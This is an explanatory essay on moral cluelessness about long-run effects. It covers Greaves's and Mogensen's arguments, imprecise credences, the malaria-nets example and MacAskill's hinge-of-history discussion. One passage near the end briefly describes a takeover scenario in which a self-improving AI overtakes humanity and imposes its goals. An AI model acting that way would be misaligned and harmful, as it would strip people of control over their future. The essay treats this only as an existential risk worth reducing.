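# Cluelessness about long-run effects, and whether living at a decisive time removes it

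## What cluelessness is and what would remove it

In moral philosophy, cluelessness is having no justified view on which of two options has the better total consequences in expectation. The total includes every effect on everyone, however late, and "in expectation" means that we weight each possible outcome by its probability. The problem is most serious for effective altruists, who give money or choose careers to do as much good as they can. A donor may have a careful estimate of what her gift will do over the next ten years, but if most of its good or harm comes centuries after her death, she may still not know whether it does more good than harm.

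One reply is that we live at an unusual time. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and some people think it is high now, mainly because of advanced AI. If so, lowering it would be clearly good, whatever else we don't know. This reply often goes together with the hinge of history hypothesis, the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. To judge the reply, we need to know what sort of ignorance cluelessness is, because some ignorance about the far future is harmless, and living at a decisive time may not remove the rest.

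### Why distant effects dominate

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and they usually count a benefit or harm the same whenever it happens. On this view, the future matters so much because so many people could live in it. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* puts births at about 130 million a year. If births continued at that rate for a million years, 130 trillion people would be born, about 16,000 for each person alive today. An act that gave each of them a one-in-a-million chance of escaping a serious injury would prevent 130 million injuries in expectation, which is far more good than almost anything a person can do for people alive today.

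Longtermists conclude that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority of our time. Strong longtermists add that far-future effects determine which options are best in our most important decisions. Both conclusions depend on the premise that we can tell which acts improve the long-run future, and cluelessness threatens that premise. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the problem also affects non-consequentialist theories, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

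Greaves thinks that the effects of our actions do not fade with time. G. E. Moore had suggested in 1903 that they do, and J. J. C. Smart in 1973 compared remote consequences to the last ripples on a pond. But helping an old lady across the road changes, by a few seconds, when she and her helper reach every later point on their way home. They delay or hurry other people, who do the same to others. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly means a different sperm and so a different child. Everything that child and her descendants do is then an effect of the help.

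The good and bad effects will not actually cancel out either. Suppose an act has *n* independent effects, each worth +1 or −1 with equal chance. The expected size of their sum, ignoring its sign, grows with the square root of *n*. It is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and about 800 for a million. The benefit of the old lady's safe crossing is very small by comparison.

### Lenman's bandit

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used these facts to object to consequentialism. His example, which Shiller quotes, is set around 100 BC in what is now southern Germany. A bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except Angie, a pregnant woman he finds hiding in a house and spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's millions of victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

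Hitler's descent from Angie is not unusual. Shiller estimates that he has roughly 2¹⁰⁰ lines of ancestry going back to her generation, far more than the number of people alive then. Most people of her time who have any twentieth-century descendants are therefore his ancestors many times over. By the same reasoning, Angie is also an ancestor of a great many people who did good.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for a 2009 ethics course, set out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. Acts that affect who will exist typically have massive consequences that nobody can trace, and so do the countless small acts that lead to them. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. So if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether anyone acts rightly, including Hitler when he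 started the Holocaust. But we know that Hitler acted wrongly, so the argument concludes that consequentialism is false.

A consequentialist could accept that we are widely ignorant of what is right. Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, points out that this ignorance would not make the theory false, though he does not expect many people to find this satisfying. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks that ignorance is not the whole problem. Suppose you helped the old lady but could have gone to the pub. Arriving a millisecond earlier or later could change which children come to exist, and the words "if you had gone to the pub" don't specify the millisecond. So on Hájek's view, there is no fact about how good the consequences of going to the pub would have been. On either view, actual consequences look like a poor guide to choice, and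 the natural response is to use probabilities instead.

### Greaves's symmetry argument

Greaves makes that move. She grants Lenman that we can almost never be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another. But on her account, *expected value* should guide our choices. To calculate an act's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

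Helping the old lady could lead, through countless causal stories, to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Each story has an exact counterpart, just as plausible, in which not helping her leads to the dictator. We have no evidence that favours either story, so we should give both the same probability. If that probability is one in a billion and the dictator would destroy a billion units of value, the two stories lower the expected value of helping and of not helping by one unit each. These reductions cancel, so helping is still better by the value of the safe crossing. Richard, likewise, had no more reason to expect a Hitler among Angie's descendants than among the people who would have lived in their place, so he was right to spare her on the evidence he had.

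The argument rests on the *principle of indifference*, on which we should give several possibilities equal probability when our evidence favours none of them. Lenman and others reject the principle, because in its unrestricted form it leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you divide them into ten colours.

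Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Everyone still uses some indifference reasoning. We assign heads a probability of one half when all we know about a coin is that it has two sides, and statisticians who analyse medical trials usually start from a "flat" prior, which is a form of indifference. Nobody has yet stated the correct restricted principle, but she thinks it very clearly applies to mirror-image stories about old ladies and dictators. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, reaches a similar position, arguing that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot reason practically without it. An Effective Altruism Forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argues that consequentialists need no such principle, since nobody has offered a reason against saving the child or helping the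 old lady. Greaves seems more persuasive here, because without some form of indifference we could not fault a person who, for no reason, was 90% confident that helping would produce the dictator.

Shiller reaches much the same result without relying entirely on the principle. He argues that if the world contains enough genuinely chancy events, the effects of routine acts on the probabilities of large-scale outcomes soon die away. He imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and another that lands tails 98% of the time. We start by tossing either coin. Whenever a coin lands on its favored side, we toss it again; otherwise, we switch to the other coin. After a hundred tosses, the result matches the bias of the starting coin a little under 51% of the time. Likewise, Richard's mercy may have made Hitler himself possible without making a genocidal dictator in the twentieth century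 any more likely. Shiller limits the claim to routine acts, ones with no irreversible bearing on the future. This excludes acts that cause or prevent human extinction, and acts that lead to *lock-in*, an event after which some feature of the world, such as who holds power, persists for a very long time.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves gives the name *simple cluelessness* to the cases in which every story that favours one option has an equally plausible counterpart that favours the other, and she regards them as no problem. Her worry is about *complex cluelessness*, which she defines by three conditions on a pair of acts A and B:

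- we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of B;
- we have some reasons to think that those of B would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the distribution of malaria nets, which saves children's lives and so changes the size of later populations. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, because one might depend on the supply of fresh water, say, and the other on how quickly larger populations invent things. The evidence for each could be strong or weak regardless of the other, so we can't appeal to symmetry to treat them as equally strong. No plausible principle requires 50% confidence in a claim whenever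 the arguments about it are inconclusive.

Greaves raises a difficulty for her own account. Plenty of ordinary decisions meet the three conditions, such as whether a government should go to war, which degree to take, or whether to have children. Most people make such choices somewhat arbitrarily and without much worry. Greaves suggests that either effective altruists worry too much or the three conditions miss what really troubles them. The donor's case may feel worse because a student who picks the wrong degree usually finds out within a few years and can change course, while a donor never learns the long-run effects of a donation. That doesn't show that the two cases differ in structure, and Greaves leaves the matter open.

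### Imprecise credences and maximality

Orthodox Bayesians, who think that a rational person has one exact probability for every claim, could dismiss all this. On their view, the donor should settle on a probability that a larger population is good, compute the expected values and act. Greaves allows that they may be right in the end, but she explores the alternative that evidence of this kind does not justify any single number. A person then has an *imprecise credence*, which means that a set of probability functions, called her *representor*, stands for her degrees of belief. Each function assigns a probability to everything she has a view about, and the representor contains all the functions that her evidence supports equally well.

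Each function gives its own expected values, so we need a rule for choosing when they differ. Under *maximality*, we prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected value on every function in the representor. An act is then permissible unless some available alternative beats it on all of them. Greaves discusses this as the "liberal" criterion.

Suppose A does better than B by 9 units if some hypothesis about the far future is true, and worse by 7 units if it is false. If the hypothesis has probability *p*, the expected value of A minus that of B is 9*p* − 7(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 7. If the evidence supports every value of *p* from 0.25 to 0.75, this difference ranges from −3 to +5, and under maximality we prefer neither option. Adding a sure bonus of 1 unit to B changes the range to −4 to +4, so we still prefer neither.

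| Probability of the hypothesis | A minus B | A minus B with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | −4 |
| 0.50 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +5 | +4 |

The range moves to between −4 and +4, and we still prefer neither. B with the bonus is certainly better than B alone, yet it is not better than A. That could not happen if A and B were equally good, since any improvement to one would then make it better than the other. Someone indifferent between two identical banknotes, for example, will take whichever one comes with an extra penny. In the clueless case the options are *incomparable*, and the bonus would have to be more than 5 units for us to prefer B, or more than 3 for us to prefer A.

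Cluelessness also differs from ordinary uncertainty about what will happen. Someone who is sure that *p* is exactly 0.5 faces the same two outcomes, a gain of 9 or a loss of 7, and has no idea which will happen. But she should choose A, because it has an expected advantage of 1 unit. With the imprecise credence, the expected value itself has no definite sign. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches a model of cluelessness without imprecise credences, partly for readers who suspect that it is only a wide spread of possible results. He thinks that orthodox decision theory cannot handle cluelessness.

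Greaves herself has doubts about maximality. It makes both options permissible, as they are for Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good bales of hay when it could simply have picked one. Donors who feel clueless do not feel that they can simply pick, and Greaves sees more promise in a rule on which it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. Her doubts are about what we may do when the options are incomparable, and they do not remove the incomparability.

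In the example, A is better than B whenever *p* is above 7/16, or about 0.44. Evidence that ruled out every lower value would remove our cluelessness, because A would then be better on every remaining function, even if *p* could still be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.75. We therefore need only enough evidence to settle which option is better, not a precise forecast of the far future. A sufficiently large and certain benefit on one side would also remove cluelessness.

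*Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, explores a different response to cluelessness, which is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and choose by the others. That could give a donor a reason to act, but it would not give her a view on which option has the better total consequences.

### Unawareness

So far we have supposed that the donor can list the possibilities, but often she cannot. *Unawareness* means not having conceived of some possible consequences, or having conceived of them only in coarse outline. A philanthropist who funded coal mines in 1800 to relieve poverty could not have given greenhouse warming a probability, because she had no hypothesis about it. Someone today can conceive of humanity settling other star systems, but that hypothesis covers such different futures that it is hard to assign it a value.

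Ordinary expected-value reasoning requires a list of outcomes with a value for each, but unawareness leaves some outcomes off the list and makes the values of others imprecise. By Greaves's argument, it is reasonable in the old lady's case to hope that the possibilities we have missed favour both options equally. This is much less clear for an act that pushes the world in some systematic direction, because the next consideration we discover may well bear on that direction. Unawareness is therefore one source of complex cluelessness, and DiGiovanni (2026) bases his whole case for cluelessness on it in *Cluelessness*.

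### Three questions for any act

Acts that people defend by appeal to a decisive time usually aim at some end state, such as humanity's survival. We can write the expected advantage of such an act over its alternative as

Δ*p* × *V* + *S*

where *V* is how much better the end state is than what would happen otherwise, Δ*p* is how much the act raises the probability of reaching it, and *S* is the expected value of all the act's other effects. Each term can vary across the representor, and each calls for its own question.

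*Outcome robustness* is how firmly we can say that the end state is better, meaning that *V* is positive. Even survival is not an easy case for somebody who expects the long-run future to contain more suffering than happiness.

*Implementation robustness* is how firmly we can say that the act moves the world towards the end state and not towards a worse one, so that Δ*p* is positive. Higher stakes don't increase it. If *V* is 1,000 and Δ*p* lies anywhere between −0.01 and +0.03, their product ranges from −10 to +30. If *V* is a hundred times larger, as it might be at a hinge of history, the product ranges from −1,000 to +3,000, and we still can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

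High stakes can keep an act's side effects from outweighing the gain from its aim. If Δ*p* is at least 0.01 on every probability function and *V* is 1,000, that gain is at least 10 units, and side effects that do 50 units of harm could still make the act a bad one. If *V* is 100,000, the gain is at least 1,000 units, and the same side effects could not outweigh it. But if a side effect changes the chance of a catastrophe, its importance also grows with the stakes.

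## Giving to malaria nets

The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated nets and gives them to people at risk of malaria, usually working with local government agencies in sub-Saharan Africa. Its donors want fewer children to die over the next few years, and hardly any give to change the far future. In the formula Δ*p* × *V* + *S*, nearly all of a donation's long-run value therefore falls under *S*, its side effects.

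In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares the foundation with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants "wish experiences" to critically ill children. In 2013 it let Miles Scott, who had finished treatment for leukaemia, spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's assistant Batkid. An average wish costs about $7,500, which would buy almost 1,700 nets at about $4.50 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2018 that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,480, so $7,500 would save one or two children. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that the nets are the better gift, because "saving a life is better than making a wish come true". Mogensen replies that this is true only if all else is equal, which it is not once we count the indirect effects.

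### From a life saved to the size of the population

A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may have children of her own. But child mortality also affects how many children parents choose to have. Parents who will depend on their children in old age may have extra children if they expect some to die. When fewer die, these parents can have smaller families.

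Let *r* be the number of births parents forgo for each child's death the nets prevent. If the nets prevent 1,000 deaths, the size of the next generation changes by 1,000 × (1 − *r*) people. It is 300 people larger if *r* is 0.7 and 200 people smaller if *r* is 1.2.

Researchers disagree about whether *r* is above or below one. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now makes the population smaller. Mogensen cites several economists who found that lower fertility offsets the survival of more children, including Murtin, who studied 1870 to 2000, and Conley, McCord and Sachs, who used malaria ecology to study fertility in Africa. Others found that births fall by less than one for each death prevented, including Bhalotra and van Soest, who studied India, and Herzer, Strulik and Vollmer, who used data for 1900 to 1999.

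These researchers compared whole countries, followed the same places over time, or looked for natural experiments. A critic could fairly say that economists now trust natural experiments more than comparisons between countries, so the evidence is less evenly balanced than a list of studies suggests. This might narrow the range for *r*. But one of the natural experiments Mogensen cites took place in twentieth-century America, and it may be weak evidence about families who receive nets today.

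### From population to everything else

Even if we learned that *r* is 0.7, so that nets enlarge the population, we would not know whether this is good. In 2007 a British parliamentary group warned that the least developed countries could hardly meet the United Nations' development goals if their populations kept growing so fast. More people also put more strain on fresh water, forests and wild species. However, the disasters that many writers in the 1960s and 1970s predicted from population growth have largely not happened.

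There are also reasons to welcome more people. Kremer found that larger populations were associated with faster technical innovation over very long stretches of history. This isn't surprising, since a larger population will invent more if each person is equally likely to invent something. Boserup argued from the history of European farming that populations which outgrew their food supply found new methods that permanently raised the number of people the land could feed.

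Even if the facts were settled, people would disagree about values. Some think that additional people with good lives make the world better. Others look only at average well-being. On that view, adding a life of suffering can be better than adding many good lives, an odd consequence called the *Sadistic Conclusion*. For example, if 100 people each have a well-being of 100, adding one person who only suffers, at −100, lowers the average to about 98, while adding 100 people with good lives, at 50 each, lowers it to 75.

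Nets could also affect income, since children who escape malaria may grow up healthier and earn more. Mogensen cites evidence from Sachs and from Bloom and colleagues that reducing disease speeds up economic growth, and work by Acemoglu and Johnson as a reason to doubt it. Faster growth could in turn affect emissions and animals. Richer people usually burn more fuel, but a richer country can also afford cleaner energy. Richer people usually eat more meat too, and if most farmed animals live badly, the harm to the animals could exceed the benefit to the family that receives the net. New farmland also leaves less room for wild animals. Many people count this as a loss, but someone who thinks most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than enjoyment would count it as a gain.

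Giving nets may also have political effects. Greaves reports Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for front-line health services, governments of poor countries may provide less care and their citizens may stop demanding it. One could also argue that parents who are not nursing sick children have more time to make demands of their government. There is no common scale for weighing Clough's argument about the habits of officials and voters against Kremer's argument about inventions.

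### How long the effects last

If all these effects faded quickly, a donor could ignore most of them. Suppose the effect of a donation on incomes halves every fifty years. After five centuries it is about a thousandth of its original size, and the total effect from the donation onward equals about 72 years at the original level. The donor would need a good estimate only for the next century or two, which is hard but not hopeless.

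Economists who study historical persistence compare places that differed long ago, for example in their institutions, and ask whether they still differ today. These comparisons can at best show that some large differences have lasted for centuries. We can't infer from them whether a much smaller change, such as a few more healthy children in one district, will last as long, and we can infer even less about the next 10,000 years.

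The possibility of extinction makes it much less important whether the effects of nets fade. If nets slightly change the pace of technology or the state of the environment for a few decades, they may slightly change the chance that humanity dies out in those decades. The loss from an extinction they helped to cause would be permanent, even if their effects on technology and the environment were temporary.

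Mogensen takes an estimate of this loss from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On a conservative projection of the future population, lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That implies a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives, so raising the risk by one in 10¹⁶ means an expected loss of at least one life. The $7,500 gift saves between one and two children. If it also raises extinction risk by two in 10¹⁶, the expected loss exceeds the lives saved.

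### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen uses these facts to argue that a donor who cares only about the total good need not prefer the nets. His argument has four premises:

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-run effects.
2. Our evidence about those effects does not justify exact probabilities, so the donor should have imprecise credences.
3. These credences are spread widely enough that the wish has higher expected value on at least one probability function in her representor.
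4. Maximality is the right rule for choosing, so she prefers one gift only if it does better on every function.

So the donor does not prefer the nets. She doesn't prefer the wish either if the nets do better on some other function, and few people would deny that they do.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, and Mogensen admits that he cannot prove it. Roger White once proposed that a person's credences should cover every chance that her evidence leaves open. James Joyce gave a counterexample in which you draw a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin with a given bias, another with the opposite bias. Your evidence leaves open almost any chance of heads, but the symmetry of the urn justifies a credence of exactly one half. So evidence that leaves open a wide range of chances does not always require a wide range of credences, and philosophers have no accepted rule for how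 wide the range should be. Mogensen appeals to intuition and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. The small threshold helps him, because anyone who denies the premise must claim that the evidence rules out an expected increase in extinction risk of two in 10¹⁶, and it is hard to see what evidence about nets could do that.

Mogensen argues only that we cannot rule out maximality. One rival rule permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function, but the two rules agree whenever there are just two options. Another, *Γ-maxmin*, requires choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Mogensen objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

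A third option can change what is permissible. Suppose the representor contains only two functions, and the gifts have these expected values:

| Gift | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | 2 | 2 |
| Nets | 1 | 5 |
| Third option | 3 | 3 |

The third option beats the wish on both functions but beats the nets on only one. Under maximality, the donor may therefore choose the nets or the third option, but not the wish. She still has no preference between the nets and the wish, but this no longer matters in practice.

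It is not clear that any such third option exists. Mogensen considers family planning, which would do more good than a wish if the world has too many people. But it could do worse if the world has too few, so it would not do better than a wish on every function.

### Should credences be precise?

Orthodox Bayesians reject the second premise. Their main argument uses a pair of bets that Mogensen takes from Adam Elga. Bet A pays $15 if a hypothesis is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B swaps the two conditions, so anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain.

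If the hypothesis has probability *p*, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* and bet B has one of 25*p* − 10. A's is positive whenever *p* is below 0.6, and B's whenever *p* is above 0.4, so someone with an exact probability will always accept at least one of the bets. But if her credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value on some of her probability functions and a negative one on others. Under maximality she may refuse A and then refuse B, and so give up the guaranteed $5 from taking both.

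One reply is that a series of choices can be irrational even when each choice in it is permissible. The donor can also compare whole plans. Taking both bets beats refusing both by $5 on every function, so under maximality she prefers the plan of taking both. She then has a reason to stick to that plan, although critics will ask why an earlier plan should bind her once she has refused A.

Using exact probabilities wouldn't help much with the nets anyway. A donor who insists on them has to decide whether the gift raises or lowers extinction risk by a few parts in 10¹⁶, and her evidence doesn't favour one such figure over another. Two careful donors with the same evidence could settle on different numbers and reach opposite conclusions about what to do, and neither could give the other a reason to agree. The orthodox Bayesian could accept this as a fact about difficult questions, but that wouldn't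 defend Singer's view that donors in general should prefer the nets.

### Exploiting the donor through trades

Another objection is that a trader can exploit anyone whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose the donor can fund a batch of nets, N, and has no preference between it and a wish, W. The trader offers to swap N for W, and she may accept. He then offers to swap W for N−, which is N less a small fee. If the fee is small enough, she has no preference between these either and may accept again. If she does, she has paid a fee to get back the nets she started with. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

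She can protect herself by refusing the first swap, since it might leave her with N− and cannot lead to anything she prefers to N. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has designed a longer series of choices to exploit this caution. At the first step she can take N− or go on. At the second she can take N−−, which is N less two fees, or go on. At the third she can take W or go on, and at the fourth she must choose between N and W−.

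A cautious donor reasons backwards from the end. At the fourth step she might pick W−, so at the third she would take W. The second step is therefore a choice between N−− and W, and she might pick either. Going on from the first step could leave her with N−− and could not lead to anything she prefers to N−. So she takes N− immediately, although she could have had N by going on to the end.

The argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options that are still open. A donor who passed up W would escape the pump if she then refused W− for being a worse version of it. Gustafsson would say that the options she passed up are sunk costs and should not affect her. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a choice between a diving holiday and a safari to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. The assumption is plausible, but not certain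 enough to force us to rank two gifts when we have no idea which is better.

Applying the argument to the nets raises two further problems. First, the pump needs a fee that makes things worse on every function. Taking away ten nets would not work as the fee, because on some functions nets are harmful and having fewer of them would be an improvement. Second, the argument could show only that the donor must rank the two gifts, not which one to rank higher, since a donor who always ranked the wish above the nets would be just as safe from the trader.

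### Deferring to what we would think if we knew more

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a puzzle about incomplete preferences, which we can adapt to the donor. A coin toss has decided which of two buttons funds nets and which funds a wish, but she hasn't seen the result. The left button also produces a small extra benefit. Each button has an even chance of funding the nets, so the left one has higher expected value on every function, and she prefers it. If she saw the result, she would be choosing either between nets with the bonus and a wish, or between a wish with the bonus and nets, and she would have no preference in either case. So she prefers the left button now, but knows she would lose that preference if she saw the result, whatever it was.

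This conflicts with the idea that we should defer to our better-informed selves. A donor who could rank nets and wishes would not face the problem, and some philosophers take this as a reason to think preferences should be complete. Hare instead gives up the principle of deference and presses the left button.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, get a similar conflict from a weaker principle, *Negative Dominance*. On this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. They imagine that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a coin toss will settle the lives of two people. In one lottery, the toss decides which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. In the other, both become bankers on tails, and on heads both become artists, slightly happier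 than the artist in the first lottery. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, so it seems better overall. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. *Share the Sugar* concludes that this is a reason to think no two lives are incomparable.

Their argument is about incomplete rankings of outcomes, whereas Mogensen's donor can rank every outcome by total welfare and be unsure only of the probabilities. The argument doesn't apply to her directly, so we need to construct a parallel case. Suppose she has two grants and could fund one batch of nets and one wish. Or she could toss a coin. On heads she would fund two batches of nets, each with a bonus of 1 unit, and on tails she would fund two wishes. Suppose also that a batch of nets is anywhere from 4 units worse than a wish to 4 units better. The table gives the advantage of each result, and of the toss as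 a whole, over funding one of each.

| Nets minus wish | Heads | Tails | Expected value of the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | +4 | +1 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| +4 | +6 | −4 | +1 |

The toss is better by 1 unit on every function, so under maximality she prefers it to funding one of each. But she prefers neither of its results to funding one of each, so to keep maximality she has to give up Negative Dominance as a rule for her preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) explores keeping Negative Dominance and instead giving up *Independence*, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option does not change which one we prefer. A donor who did this could not prefer the toss, so she would have to give up maximality too.

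Tarsney and colleagues themselves think that giving up Negative Dominance is the most natural move for people who believe in incomparability. Doing so has a real drawback, but it seems tolerable. Like the money pump, the objection gives the donor no reason to put the nets first, because it would count equally against her if she swapped the names of the two gifts.

### Is it more certain that saving lives is better?

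The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell would reject the argument because of its conclusion. He thinks the claim that saving a child does more good than granting a wish is more obvious than the claim that every premise of a long philosophical argument is true. So we should conclude that some premise is false, even if we can't say which. This reply may be enough to set aside the bare possibility that a child will be the ancestor of a dictator. The disputes about population and growth are harder to dismiss, since there is evidence on both sides.

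Mogensen has some sympathy with Chappell's position. He is inclined to believe that the usual effective altruist rankings are true, and compares his own argument to sceptical arguments that philosophers cannot answer but do not accept. But he knows of no decision theory that supports those rankings while also giving the long run its full weight and reflecting how uncertain we are.

Chappell's certainty probably comes from the direct effect. We know that a child's life matters more than a day as Batkid, and many of us also think we have a duty to rescue people that doesn't depend on what happens in a thousand years. But we can't infer from either belief that the total consequences are better, because they are the sum of a vast number of effects and we have no obvious way to intuit that sum. The objection therefore supports continuing to give to the foundation, but it gives us little reason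 to think we know the total effects of doing so.

Some people instead defend the nets with a wager. If we are clueless, it doesn't matter which gift we choose, and if we are not, the nets are better, so we may as well choose them. But this assumes that a donor who was not clueless would favour the nets, when she might have learned that they do more harm than good.

### Does every act have the same problem?

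*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply to Greaves, argues against the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. The old lady you help across the road may tell her grandchildren about it. Children who hear such stories may grow up more generous, and some may become effective altruists who give to malaria charities. Helping her would then have systematic effects, and we would be as clueless about them as we are about the effects of the nets.

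The story has no equally plausible mirror image, since seeing an act of kindness is unlikely to make people crueller. It seems to show that few acts are perfectly simple. Some readers conclude that complex cluelessness is only more of the same ordinary uncertainty, and that we can handle both in the same way, but a difference of degree can still matter. We can at least say that the small systematic effects we can think of in the old lady's case start out in a good direction, whereas we do not even know whether the first effect of the nets is a larger or a smaller population. And if the distinction does fail, the wish also has unknown systematic effects, which makes it even harder to compare with the nets.

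### What an argument from existential risk would need

More research on malaria would not make the case for nets much stronger, because the dispute is mostly about what happens after the children survive. A change in existential risk could outweigh all of an act's other effects. An act aimed at that risk therefore has one advantage over nets, which affect it only through population, growth and politics.

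An act has this advantage only if its effect has a minimum size that holds on every function in the representor. Suppose the act lowers extinction risk by at least one in 10¹², while its side effects raise the risk by at most one in 10¹⁴. The act is then better than a wish on every function, provided that survival is good and no other side effect is nearly as large. Giving to nets might change extinction risk by anything from a fall of one in 10¹⁴ to a rise of the same size. A higher estimate of today's risk would not narrow that range and could widen it, because a small change in the pace of technology might matter more in a dangerous century.

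Mogensen doubts that work on existential risk can meet this standard. We cannot wait thousands of years to see whether an attempt to shape the future succeeded, so we rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in fields where we can check them. His doubt would apply much less to a danger whose size we could measure in advance and whose remedy we could test before we needed it.

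## Whether this century is decisive

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought science and technology were changing the world faster than ever and would soon let us transform ourselves and our successors. If we acted wisely, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, ours may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because no other intelligent beings would carry on if we died out.

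Parfit asserted this more than he argued for it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020), an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, describes two worldviews that could support it. One is the *time of perils*, a name he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, existential risk is high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if we survive a short period. Nuclear weapons gave us the power to destroy ourselves, and engineered pathogens may soon add to it. Within a few centuries we will either have learned to control such dangers or have spread to other planets.

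High risk alone would not make the present decisive. If the risk stayed high forever, humanity would have no long future to protect. If it were going to rise further, later people might have better opportunities to reduce it. And if nobody could lower it, the danger would not affect what we should do.

The other worldview is *value lock-in*, the view that some technology will soon let the people or machines that control it preserve their values indefinitely. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, have described the best-known version, in which an AI that can improve its own intelligence might overtake all of humanity within days or weeks. Its goals, or the goals of whoever controlled it, would then determine what happens to every part of the universe we could ever reach.

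### What MacAskill means by influence

MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person can do then by spending one unit of resources directly. Saving money for later and recruiting other altruists do not count as direct spending. He chose this definition to help decide whether altruists should act now or leave their resources to later people. His version of the hinge of history hypothesis says that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live, which could mean being in the top million.

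On this definition, a time can be pivotal without being influential. A hunter-gatherer might have had a chance to shape the whole human future but no way of knowing it. MacAskill makes the same point about the present in his 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of the chapter. We may live at a transformative moment but be so bad at predicting the effects of our actions, or so "clueless about what the right values are", that later people could use our resources better. In that case, he would not call our time exceptionally influential.

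We use our own probabilities to estimate how influential future people will be. Suppose the right use of some money is worth 1 unit and the wrong use is worth nothing. If we have a 60% chance of choosing the right use and our successors have an 80% chance, the money has an expected value of 0.6 units if we spend it and 0.8 if they do.

### The low prior

MacAskill's main argument against the hypothesis starts from the *self-sampling assumption* that we should reason as if each of us were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. A random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland. Similarly, if humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each as live on Earth, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and our prior chance of being among the million most influential would be one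 in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be one in a hundred million.

Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of evidence by how many times likelier that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual 5% significance threshold gives a factor of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for a time of perils or a lock-in consists mostly of informal arguments about future events, and MacAskill doubts that these arguments deserve much more weight than a good trial.

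He also finds the hypothesis "fishy", which is worse than being improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely improbable, but we still believe it when we see it dealt. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if we conclude that we live at the most important moment in history, it is more likely that we made a mistake in our reasoning than that we are right. Other people have thought the same about their own time. Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

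In the 2019 post, MacAskill guesses that about one of the past hundred centuries would have given its inhabitants strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the hinge. That would make evidence like ours at most a hundred times more likely if we live at the hinge than if we don't. He considers the guess generous to the hinge hypothesis, since early Christians, Reformation Protestants and people who lived through the world wars could all have thought their own time decisive. His final probability for the hypothesis was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the figure felt made up and unstable.

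The probability that ours is the most influential century depends heavily on the prior. If civilisation lasts for 10,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the odds that it is ours are 1 to 9,999. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 raises them to 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. If we start at 5% instead, the odds are 1 to 19, and the same evidence raises them to 100 to 19, or about 84%.

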